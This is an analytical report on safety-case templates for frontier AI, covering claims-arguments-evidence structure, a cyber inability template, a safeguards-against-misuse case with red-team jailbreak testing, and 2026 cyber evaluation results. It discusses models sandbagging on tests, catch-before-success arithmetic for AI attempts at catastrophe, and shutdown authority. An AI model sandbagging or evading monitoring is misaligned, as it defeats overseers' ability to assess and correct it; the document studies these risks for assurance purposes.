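# Safety-case templates for AI systems: their claims, their unchecked assumptions, and how cases fail when joined

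## What a safety case is and how a template is built

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually before a major decision such as whether to start operating. A reviewer looks for flaws in the argument, and the decision-maker then reads the result. The practice is new in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers, government institutes and companies have been trying since 2024 to write safety cases for the most capable models. Much of what they have published is templates, which are reusable outlines of an argument that someone else has to fill in for a particular system.

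Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. British nuclear site licences still require the holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022).

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI. Researchers and legislators were already asking developers to show that their systems were safe, but without saying what would count as showing it. Clymer and colleagues proposed a fairly narrow standard, under which the developer should argue that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe over a fixed period of deployment is below some threshold such as 0.1%.

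### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the more general account, which is the most useful one for reading the templates. The paper uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. It divides a safety case into four components.

The *objectives* define "safe enough". For example, an objective might require that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stay below one in ten million. Early AI cases were expected to use something much looser, such as "no unacceptable risk", because nobody could yet measure risk that precisely.

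The *arguments* break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence is good enough to believe those claims. The burden of proof is on the author, so the reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

The *evidence* consists of observable facts that support the lowest-level claims. It can include test results, expert surveys, mathematical proofs and written plans for handling an incident. A reviewer has to check whether the evidence is accurate and whether it is relevant to the claim.

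The *scope* is the range of conditions under which the case holds: which version of the system, with which safeguards, open to which users, for how long, and after which modifications. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the changes exceed this allowance, the developer must write a new case.

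Of the four, scope is probably where AI differs most from a nuclear plant. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers release these models for open-ended use by very large numbers of people, so nobody can go through the risky situations one at a time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas an aircraft designer works from a specification. They also note that when an organisation builds on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, so the configuration running is no longer the one that was assured.

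Across all four components, a safety case is about outcomes, so "The developer followed the industry's best testing practice" can be evidence but not the conclusion. Safety cases have a long history, but whether they make systems safer is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

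### Claims, arguments and evidence in a worked example

Many of the AI templates use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, evidence is a reference to something like a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors usually draw the case as a tree, with the *top-level claim* at the top.

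*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that shows the parts of a safety case. It expands a small part of the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed template for a frontier model. Barrett and colleagues invented the specifics for illustration and don't present the argument as a strong one.

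The claim is that an AI system poses no risk of harm from *novel* cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any on record. A developer can't test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. The argument is instead that people will spot the new kind of attack and take the system offline before the damage gets too large.

The argument for this uses *decomposition*, which splits a claim into smaller claims that are supposed to cover it completely. One smaller claim is that detecting a new attack type and taking the AI offline will require at most seven days. Another is that a novel AI-enabled attack won't do more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. The first of these splits again into claims about incident monitoring, revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for shutting off the system.

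Even if those three claims are true, they don't establish the seven-day claim on their own. If the time limits for the three activities add up to exactly seven days, a weekend's wait between two of them makes the larger claim false. The argument therefore needs a *side-claim*, a statement that justifies the step from the three claims to the larger one. Here, the side-claim is that the activities follow one another without delay. In logical terms, it justifies the conditional $(C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge C_3) \rightarrow C$, where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are the three claims and $C$ is the seven-day claim. $C$ then follows by modus ponens, so the difficult part of the step is showing that the side-claim is true.

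The $1 billion claim needs a different method because nobody can measure the harm from a future attack. The example uses *substitution*, which replaces a claim with a similar one that somebody can check. The replacement claim is that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. The side-claim here has to justify treating past attacks as a guide to AI-enabled ones, which is difficult. The two halves of the example also seem mismatched. The historical claim counts losses from the day of detection, while the seven-day limit includes the time it takes to detect the attack, so the historical claim would leave out losses from before anyone noticed. In AI cases, the most common substitution replaces a claim about what a model could do in the world with a claim about its score on a test, and a similar mismatch can occur there.

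The *evidence* is at the bottom of the tree. For the emergency protocol, it is a record of a successful test. This step also needs a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues then attach a *defeater*, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Their defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure.

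The shutdown test can illustrate the three kinds of defeater. A record of a real emergency in which the shutdown overran its limit would *rebut* the claim. Proof that someone had measured the shutdown time incorrectly would *undermine* the evidence. If everyone on shift knew the test was coming, that would *undercut* the inference from the test to a real emergency, even if the measurement was accurate. Barrett and colleagues also mention a gap in their own fragment, which considers only monetary harm.

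Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a fragment with seven components, 95% confidence in the overall claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. This assumes that every component must hold and that the doubts are independent. With several separate arguments for the same claim, less confidence in each component could be enough.

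In practice, side-claims are often left out. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) for conciseness, but say that a real application would have to state and justify them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method that Barrett and colleagues follow, partly addresses this problem. It limits authors to five types of argument step, each with explicit side conditions, and requires them to search systematically for defeaters.

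Goal Structuring Notation, which Clymer and colleagues use, is the main alternative to CAE and has goals where CAE has claims. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) warns that elaborate diagrams of this sort can give both makers and readers false confidence. Haddon-Cave, a judge, led the inquiry into a British military aircraft whose safety case had missed the fire risk that killed all 14 people on board.

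### Four families of argument

CAE does not specify what kind of argument to use. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible safety arguments for AI systems into four families, which they illustrated with an analogy in which the AI system is a robber and the harm is the theft of a diamond.

- An *inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, much as an infant who can't walk couldn't steal the diamond.
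- A *control* argument is that the system can't cause the harm given the restrictions that its developer has put in place, as a robber in jail can't reach the diamond.
- A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system wouldn't cause the harm even if it could, like a capable robber with a strong commitment to obeying the law.
- A *deference* argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers have judged the system safe, as an owner might take a security manager's word about the diamond.

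Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their systems improved. An inability argument is the easiest to make, but it fails once the system becomes capable enough. Buhl and colleagues made the same prediction, and added that in late 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting the other three arguments.

Two narrower terms help describe the templates that followed. A *safeguard argument* is the argument that protections around a system stop or deter people who want to misuse it. An *alignment argument*, which belongs to the trustworthiness family, is the argument that the system will behave well even when it could do harm.

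### Templates, sketches, filled-in cases and risk reports

People use "safety case" loosely for several kinds of document, and the differences affect how much a reader can conclude from one.

A *template* is an argument with the facts left blank. Where a test result would go, it describes the result a developer would need, for instance that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. A reader can check whether the argument would hold if every blank were filled with a favourable result, but cannot infer from the template that any actual system is safe.

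A *sketch* is less complete. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out to produce sketches for models more advanced than any that existed, so it had to guess how particular safety methods would turn out. AISI reasoned that a detailed guess is easier to check for holes than a high-level argument. However, a sketch built around one set of guesses applies to fewer systems than a template does.

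A *filled-in case* concerns a particular system. It contains actual results and a scope that outsiders can compare with how people use the system.

A developer's *risk report* is its assessment of the risk from a particular model. It may contain most of the material of a safety case, and sometimes the two differ only in layout. But the author of a risk report can stop at an estimate ("the risk is low") without arguing that this level is acceptable, and has no notation that makes the side-claims explicit. Buhl and colleagues reasonably say that a collection of relevant information becomes a safety case only when the author explains why it is enough. They make a similar point about *safety frameworks*, the company-wide policies in which developers say what dangerous capabilities they will test for and how they will respond. Showing that a model complies with the framework isn't sufficient,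 because the safety case also has to justify the framework.

### Monitoring, access and correction authority

The seven-day argument depends on somebody noticing the attack, the developer still being able to reach the system, and somebody switching it off. These are facts about people and institutions that no test of the model could establish. Similar dependencies recur across AI safety cases, often as side-claims or background conditions supported by little evidence.

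*Monitoring* is the assumption that someone will notice when things go wrong or when the case stops being true. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch the system, its downstream uses and the wider landscape of cyber threats, probably with help from specialists and governments. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep checking the numbers in the case. For example, if the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure that rate after release. Clymer and colleagues would have outside auditors check whether the case still holds.

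*Access* covers who can use, inspect or copy the system. Much of this depends on who has the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's protections, so Clymer and colleagues require secure weights for some arguments, including trustworthiness arguments. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer who publishes the weights can't effectively take the model offline afterwards, which would remove the basis for the seven-day argument. Access also limits reviewers, who can check only what they are allowed to see.

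*Correction authority* is the recognised and practical power to change, restrict, withdraw or shut down a system. The term is this report's own, for something the templates depend on but call by different names. Goemans and colleagues call for a "revision protocol" and an "emergency protocol". Clymer and colleagues write of a developer's "response policy", and separately of regulators revoking a system's certification.

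Some arithmetic from Clymer and colleagues shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as anyone catches one of them making a serious attempt at catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p_s$, and someone catches it with probability $p_c$, then the probability that a success comes before the first catch is roughly

$$\frac{p_s}{p_s + p_c}$$

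With illustrative values of 1% for success and 50% for being caught, that comes to about 2%. Now keep the monitoring exactly as good, but suppose that nobody acts on what it turns up. Over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. (Both figures treat the attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that they wouldn't be, because a system could learn from attempts that nobody caught.)

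So a reviewer has to ask both whether someone can act and whether they will. Developers have strong incentives against shutting down a model or pulling it from the market, so Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that they won't act as a defeater in their template and leave the remedy to whoever writes the full case. The person who notices a problem may also work for a different organisation from the person who can fix it. For example, a business that runs its product on another company's model could monitor the product closely but have no say over the model. This is one of the problems that can arise when safety cases from different parties are joined.

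## The cyber inability template (2024)

The seven-day argument about novel cyberattacks expands one branch of a template by Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI. In 2024, developers were already relying on the argument, mostly unwritten, that a model was acceptable to release because it did badly on hacking tests. The rest of the template sets out this argument in CAE so that people can see where it might fail. Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks because researchers already understood that risk fairly well. They describe the template as a proof of concept, and it contains no results from a real model.

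### From the overall objective to a testable question

The template has nine levels, numbered 0 to 8. Each part's label gives its type (C for claim, E for evidence, D for defeater) and its level. An "x" at the end marks a side-claim, usually that a list is complete.

Level 0 is the objective for the whole safety case, that the system is safe enough to deploy. Goemans and colleagues don't give this objective a numerical threshold. They assume that someone has already decided, outside the safety case, how much risk is acceptable given the system's benefits. Level 1 divides the objective into risk domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI. The template develops only the cyber claim (C1.1), that deploying the system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk.

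Level 2 splits this into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones. The first (C2.1) is that the system wouldn't "uplift" attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, where uplift means raising an attacker to the ability of someone in a higher tier. The second (C2.2) is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Only C2.1 leads to any testing of the model.

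Level 3 turns C2.1 into a list of risk models, each combining a threat actor, a harm vector (the type of attack) and a target. The actors come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. The worked example uses a *technical non-expert*, such as a data analyst who knows little about security and has $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up is the *cybersecurity apprentice*, who has one to three years of professional experience and a similar budget. Claim C3.1 is that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.

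Developers can't test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues want them to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That inference is fairly safe only if AI systems find tasks difficult in the same order as people do, and they don't. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, yet easily completes others that humans find hard. So a model could be useless to the analyst and still save an expert weeks of work on one difficult step.

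The definition of uplift leaves another gap. A model that lets an apprentice attack a hundred targets instead of one would pass, because it hasn't moved anybody up a tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, and list larger and more frequent attacks and AI systems that attack on their own as subjects for further research.

### From the question to a test score

Nobody can run the experiment on a real power grid, so level 4 replaces real attacks with proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can grade them by checking whether the player found the string. The example uses one set of challenges for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them, with score thresholds that correspond to the tiers of attacker.

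Level 5 concerns the quality of the tasks and thresholds. The tasks should predict whether the model could help with a real attack (C5.1). The thresholds should match what real people score (C5.2), which requires finding out how non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, though volunteers don't have a criminal's motivation or constraints. Goemans and colleagues give two defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does poorly on (D5.1), and scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines skills (D5.2).

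Level 6 covers ways to run the test. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the challenges with the model's help. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, either alone or with occasional hints from an evaluator. Automated tests matter because someone with technical skills could build an agent that performs better than they would by chatting with the model.

The test result enters at level 7. In the example, C7.1 is that the model didn't score higher than the apprentice baseline in an automated test with human oversight. A model that scores exactly at the baseline satisfies C7.1, but an analyst using it could then work at apprentice level, which C3.1 is supposed to rule out. Anyone filling in the template should set the limit below the baseline, and probably well below it, because the baselines will be rough.

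A low score might also mean that the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability. Level 8 covers two possible causes. The first is *prosaic underelicitation* (C8.1), which means the evaluators put too little effort into prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. Evaluators can stop fairly early if that attacker is the analyst, but if it is a nation state they need to continue until more work brings little improvement. The second is *sandbagging* (C8.2), which means the model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues rely on fine-tuning as evidence against both. They warn that some attackers will have better training data than the evaluators (D8.2) or will keep their improvements secret (D8.1), and recommend conservative thresholds to compensate.

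### Claims that nothing is missing

The template includes evidence for some of its side-claims about completeness. For example, outside experts can review the list of risk models. Goemans and colleagues leave three others as assumptions:

- **C2.x:** conventional and novel attacks together cover every cyberattack that could make the risk unacceptable.
- **C5.x:** if the tasks and thresholds are adequate, the proxy tasks are adequate overall.
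- **C8.x:** too little effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of a misleadingly low score.

C2.x is harmless or very nearly so, because Goemans and colleagues treat conventional and novel attacks as opposites, which makes the side-claim true by definition. But their glossary defines conventional attacks as using well-understood, currently observed techniques, and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described but nobody has carried out fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would close this gap, though C2.2 would then have to cover more attacks.

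The other two side-claims are about the world and could be false. C8.x looks especially weak because the glossary defines prosaic underelicitation as effort that falls short of what the attacker could "reasonably foreseeably" achieve. If attackers later find a technique that nobody could have foreseen, the old score was misleading even though neither of the two causes applies.

Something similar has already happened with *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens per attempt to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025, raising the cap rarely changed the results, so a low cap was reasonable. The AI Security Institute and the company Irregular then found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A careful evaluator using a standard cap could have underestimated such a model, even if the model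 was not deliberately underperforming.

When Goemans and colleagues illustrate how to split cyber risk into separate risk models, they also assume, in a footnote, that the total risk is acceptable if each separate risk is. This isn't true by definition either, because several risks just under a limit can easily exceed it together. They treat the same point more carefully at level 1, where a side-claim about the total (C1.X) needs support, probably from outside assessors.

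### Novel attacks and the developer's promises

Since no test of the model can cover unknown attacks, Goemans and colleagues support C2.2 with evidence about the developer:

- monitoring for new kinds of attack (E2.1)
- a revision protocol, which is a policy document on how the developer will update the safety case when threats change (E2.2)
- an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly (E2.3)

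The three items are promises about what the developer will do, so only half of the "inability argument" is about what the model can't do. A model that could invent new attacks would satisfy C2.2 as easily as one that couldn't, provided the developer had the same monitoring and protocols. The evidence is also too weak to support a claim of "no risk". Monitoring will often detect an attack only after someone has launched it, so at best the three items show that the harm from a novel attack would stay limited. The only evidence about models themselves is a remark that earlier language models hadn't led to novel attacks.

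Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the main problems. Harm could arrive faster than the developer can notice and respond, particularly through downstream use of models with published weights (D2.1), and the template offers no remedy for this. The developer also has an incentive not to shut a model down (D2.2). Published weights also make E2.3 nearly worthless, since nobody can recall the copies.

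Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely the defeaters were to hold by polling a panel of 50 simulated experts, who could revise their answers over up to five rounds. All 50 were copies of the small language model GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles such as economist or futurist. The panel gave 71% for D2.1 and 67% for D2.2. These numbers probably don't deserve much weight, because seven of the eight defeaters came out between 62% and 73%, which looks more like one model's default answer than seven separate judgements. Barrett and colleagues had checked the method on 100 forecasting questions, where it was better calibrated than human forecasters, but those questions had clear yes-or-no outcomes, and it is much less clear what would settle whether "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns".

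### The objection that C2.2 has no argument

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the template from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. They object that it supports claim C2.2 directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two, and so misses a core aspect of safety case notation.

They are right that the diagram attaches E2.1, E2.2 and E2.3 directly to the claim, with no side-claim to explain why this evidence is sufficient. But the objection is too strong as a general rule about notation, because CAE has a standard step called *evidence incorporation*, in which evidence supports a claim directly, usually at the bottom of the tree. Feakins and colleagues' example in Goal Structuring Notation also has evidence directly under its lowest goals.

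The evidence for C2.2 doesn't directly support it. A test log can directly support "the model scored 40%", but getting from a monitoring plan to "the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" takes further reasoning. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example shows that this reasoning can be supplied, but it only limits the damage to $1 billion, so it doesn't establish "no risk" either. Feakins and colleagues have therefore found a real fault, but adding the missing argument step only shows where the fault is and doesn't fix it.

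Their broader complaint is more damaging to the template. Aircraft are safe, they say, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not because test planes failed to crash. They think AI safety cases too often argue only that the developer found nothing wrong at release. C2.1 is about as pure an example as one could find, since it depends almost entirely on test scores and takes no account of how the developer built the model. (C2.2 at least continues after release.)

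### Cyber test results in 2026

The apprentice threshold was sensible when the template appeared. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, puts AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. AISI sorts its tasks into tiers very similar to the template's, so these figures are a rough guide to whether C7.1 would hold. They don't include a human apprentice's score on the same tasks, which makes the 50% hard to interpret.

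The 2026 results are easier to interpret because the scores are so high that the missing human baseline hardly matters. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) apprentice-level tasks in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model also succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

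AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and others soon followed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2. Both models are Chinese and have publicly available weights.

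| Model | Weights | Full attack completed | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | closed | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | open | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The results count against C5.x as well as C2.1. On separate tasks, Claude Mythos Preview was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, but in the simulation it got six steps further on average. A developer who followed the template's example and used only separate challenges would have missed most of that difference. Goemans and colleagues anticipated this problem in D5.2.

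The two rows for Claude Mythos Preview cover different versions of the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a later version of the same model can change the institute's estimates considerably, even without a new release. A safety case for the version AISI tested first wouldn't cover the later one.

"The Last Ones" is an easy target in some ways. It has no active defenders, it doesn't penalise the attacker for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI said in April that it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

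AISI has since built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. Both costs are well within the $1,000 that the template allows its data analyst.

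AISI attached many caveats, including that the simulation had automated protection but no human defenders, that some security features were turned off, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

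AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which is the right condition for testing C2.1 because the claim has to hold "even absent safeguards". The usual caveat that the public versions should be harder to misuse therefore doesn't help an inability argument.

A more relevant limitation is that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the subject of C3.1. If a model can carry out the attack alone, the analyst mostly needs to be able to start it, though that still takes some skill and a way to reach the target. So the model's ability is strong evidence, but not proof, that the analyst could carry out the attack with its help.

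The same result is also relevant to C2.2. AISI observed the models doing original security research and devising new techniques when they got stuck, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. It is unclear whether these count as novel attacks in the template's sense, because breaking into a corporate network is a familiar type of attack, but nobody "currently observes" a newly invented technique. The difference between the two glossary definitions therefore matters more than it did in 2024.

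About eleven of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs would fit back to back in seven days, the illustrative limit for detecting a novel attack and taking the AI offline. Attacks on real, defended networks would probably be slower, but an attacker could also run several copies at once.

### Models that could still support an inability claim

The AI Security Institute (AISI) expected the inability argument to stop working eventually. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, its post accompanying the template, says that confidence in the argument should fall as test scores approach the thresholds. The argument no longer works for the strongest closed models of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, for example, can't support an inability argument, because such an argument requires failure on the easiest dangerous tasks and Zero Energy was the hardest simulation AISI had.

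Developers of open-weight models need an inability argument more than anyone, since users can remove the safeguards, but developers of the most capable open models can no longer make one. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on separate tasks at all four difficulty levels, and estimated that the best open models trail the closed ones by four to seven months. Kimi K3 has completed the 32-step attack, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that its developer, Moonshot, has released the weights.

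Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it less capable of attacks, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, so the changes doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include development decisions like this. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far from inability, since it outperformed its predecessor, which could already complete the simulated attack.

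Moonshot's stated aim, to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", was also more modest than C2.1. A model can meet that standard and still turn a data analyst into a capable attacker, if another model already could.

A developer could probably still make the claim for weaker models, including those at the 2023 level, with a success rate below 9% on apprentice tasks, and many small or specialised models. Filtering training data much more heavily might extend the claim to somewhat stronger models, though Moonshot's result isn't encouraging. For models near the 50% level of 2025, whether the claim holds depends on how human apprentices score on the same tasks. Whichever model it tests, the developer should use current tools and large token budgets, because attackers will have both.

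For more capable systems, AISI's post suggests arguing that safeguards prevent misuse. It adds that this argument would still need one inability claim: that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

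## The example case for safeguards against misuse (2025)

When a model is capable enough to help with a serious attack, its developer can still argue that safeguards make that help too slow and troublesome to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), sets out this argument for a hypothetical developer that runs its assistant on its own servers. In the example, capability tests have shown that the assistant would help people cause large-scale harm if it answered every request, so the developer can't make an inability argument.

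Developers were already paying people to attack their safeguards, but a developer can't decide whether to release a model just from knowing that the testers needed, say, seven hours to get past them. AISI, where several of the co-authors work, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers needed a measure of safeguard strength and a threshold on that measure for a given level of risk. The case measures strength as the extra time a misuser would need because of the safeguards, converts that time into expected harm, and compares the harm with a limit.

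The top-level claim (C0) is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm by more than a set amount, such as a number of deaths per year. It rests on three claims:

- **C1:** the assistant can't add serious risk except by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
- **C2:** if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
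- **C3:** the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

Most of the paper is about C2. C1 is a broad inability claim. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so C1 rules out serious help to experts and serious harm by the model acting alone. The only evidence the paper offers for C1 is expert judgement of the capability tests.

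In cybersecurity, C1 is already false for some models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore plans for both well-resourced attackers and harmful actions by the model that nobody asked for. A safety case for such a model would need a separate argument about each risk.

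### Measuring the effort

A *jailbreak* is a way to make a model give help that its safeguards are supposed to block, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests. The developer in the example trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and retrains the system every 24 hours against any it finds.

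To test these defences, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. They keep the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. A *red team*, made up of hired testers and members of the public who compete for bounties, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

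Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that any error is cautious, meaning that it underestimates the effort a misuser would need. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real misuser needs particular answers in a particular order. The testers also know at least as much about the safeguards as a misuser would, earn bonuses for breaking them, and own no shares in the developer.

Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and adds time to their score. A different red team estimates how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Adding the two results could overstate the effort misuse requires if one weakness defeats several safeguards.

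### From effort to expected harm

The *uplift model* turns the effort into harm. (Uplift here means added expected harm, not raising an attacker to a higher tier as in the cyber template.) Experts on the threat estimate four inputs:

- $a$, the expected number of attempts per year
- $D$, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- $T$, the time that a misuser puts into an attempt, with probability density $f_T(t)$
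- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds if the developer doesn't release the assistant

They also use capability tests to help estimate $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and $Q$, the number of harmful requests a novice would make to it per unit of time. The red team supplies $E(r)$, the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests.

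The expected yearly harm in a scenario $A$ is

$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

and the uplift is the difference between releasing the protected assistant and releasing nothing:

$$U(A_{\text{post}}) = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}})$$

(The paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ in its formula for $R(A_{\text{none}})$. This must be a slip, since the definitions call for $p_{\text{none}}$.) The chance of success with the protected assistant comes from

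$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r/Q$ is the time a novice would need to make $r$ requests of an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, novices take $E(r)$ longer to make the same progress, and some will give up before then.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, a success kills 100 people, and the average attempt lasts 100 working days. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.1 points with an unprotected assistant. Because the chance rises linearly with days worked, the calculation needs only the average length of an attempt, not how much the lengths vary. The expected harm is then 10 deaths a year without the assistant and 100 with an unprotected one.

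Now suppose a novice makes one request per day of progress, and the red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes four days per request. Each day of progress then takes five days, so the average attempt has a 2% chance of success instead of 10%. The expected harm is 20 deaths a year, and the uplift is 10. If the threshold is 15, the developer can release the assistant.

| True effort per request | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
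|---|---|---|
| none (no safeguards) | 100 | 90 |
| 0.4 days | 71 | 61 |
| 4 days (the estimate) | 20 | 10 |
| 40 days | 2 | −8 |

If the true effort is a tenth of the estimate, the uplift is 61 deaths a year, about four times the threshold. A much smaller error would also make the case fail, since the uplift is already 15 at three days per request.

Underestimating the effort matters far less. The negative uplift in the last row is an artefact, because novices in the model keep making the same requests however long each one takes. Real novices would stop using the assistant, and the uplift would be about zero. So overestimating the effort tenfold understates the harm by about 51 deaths a year, while underestimating it tenfold overstates the harm by only about 10. This supports Clymer and colleagues' preference for cautious estimates, though they also warn that too much caution means "crying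 wolf" and burdening developers unnecessarily.

The result also depends on the shape of the success curve, which nobody knows. If the chance of success rose with the square of time spent, the same fivefold slowdown would cut that chance by a factor of 25.

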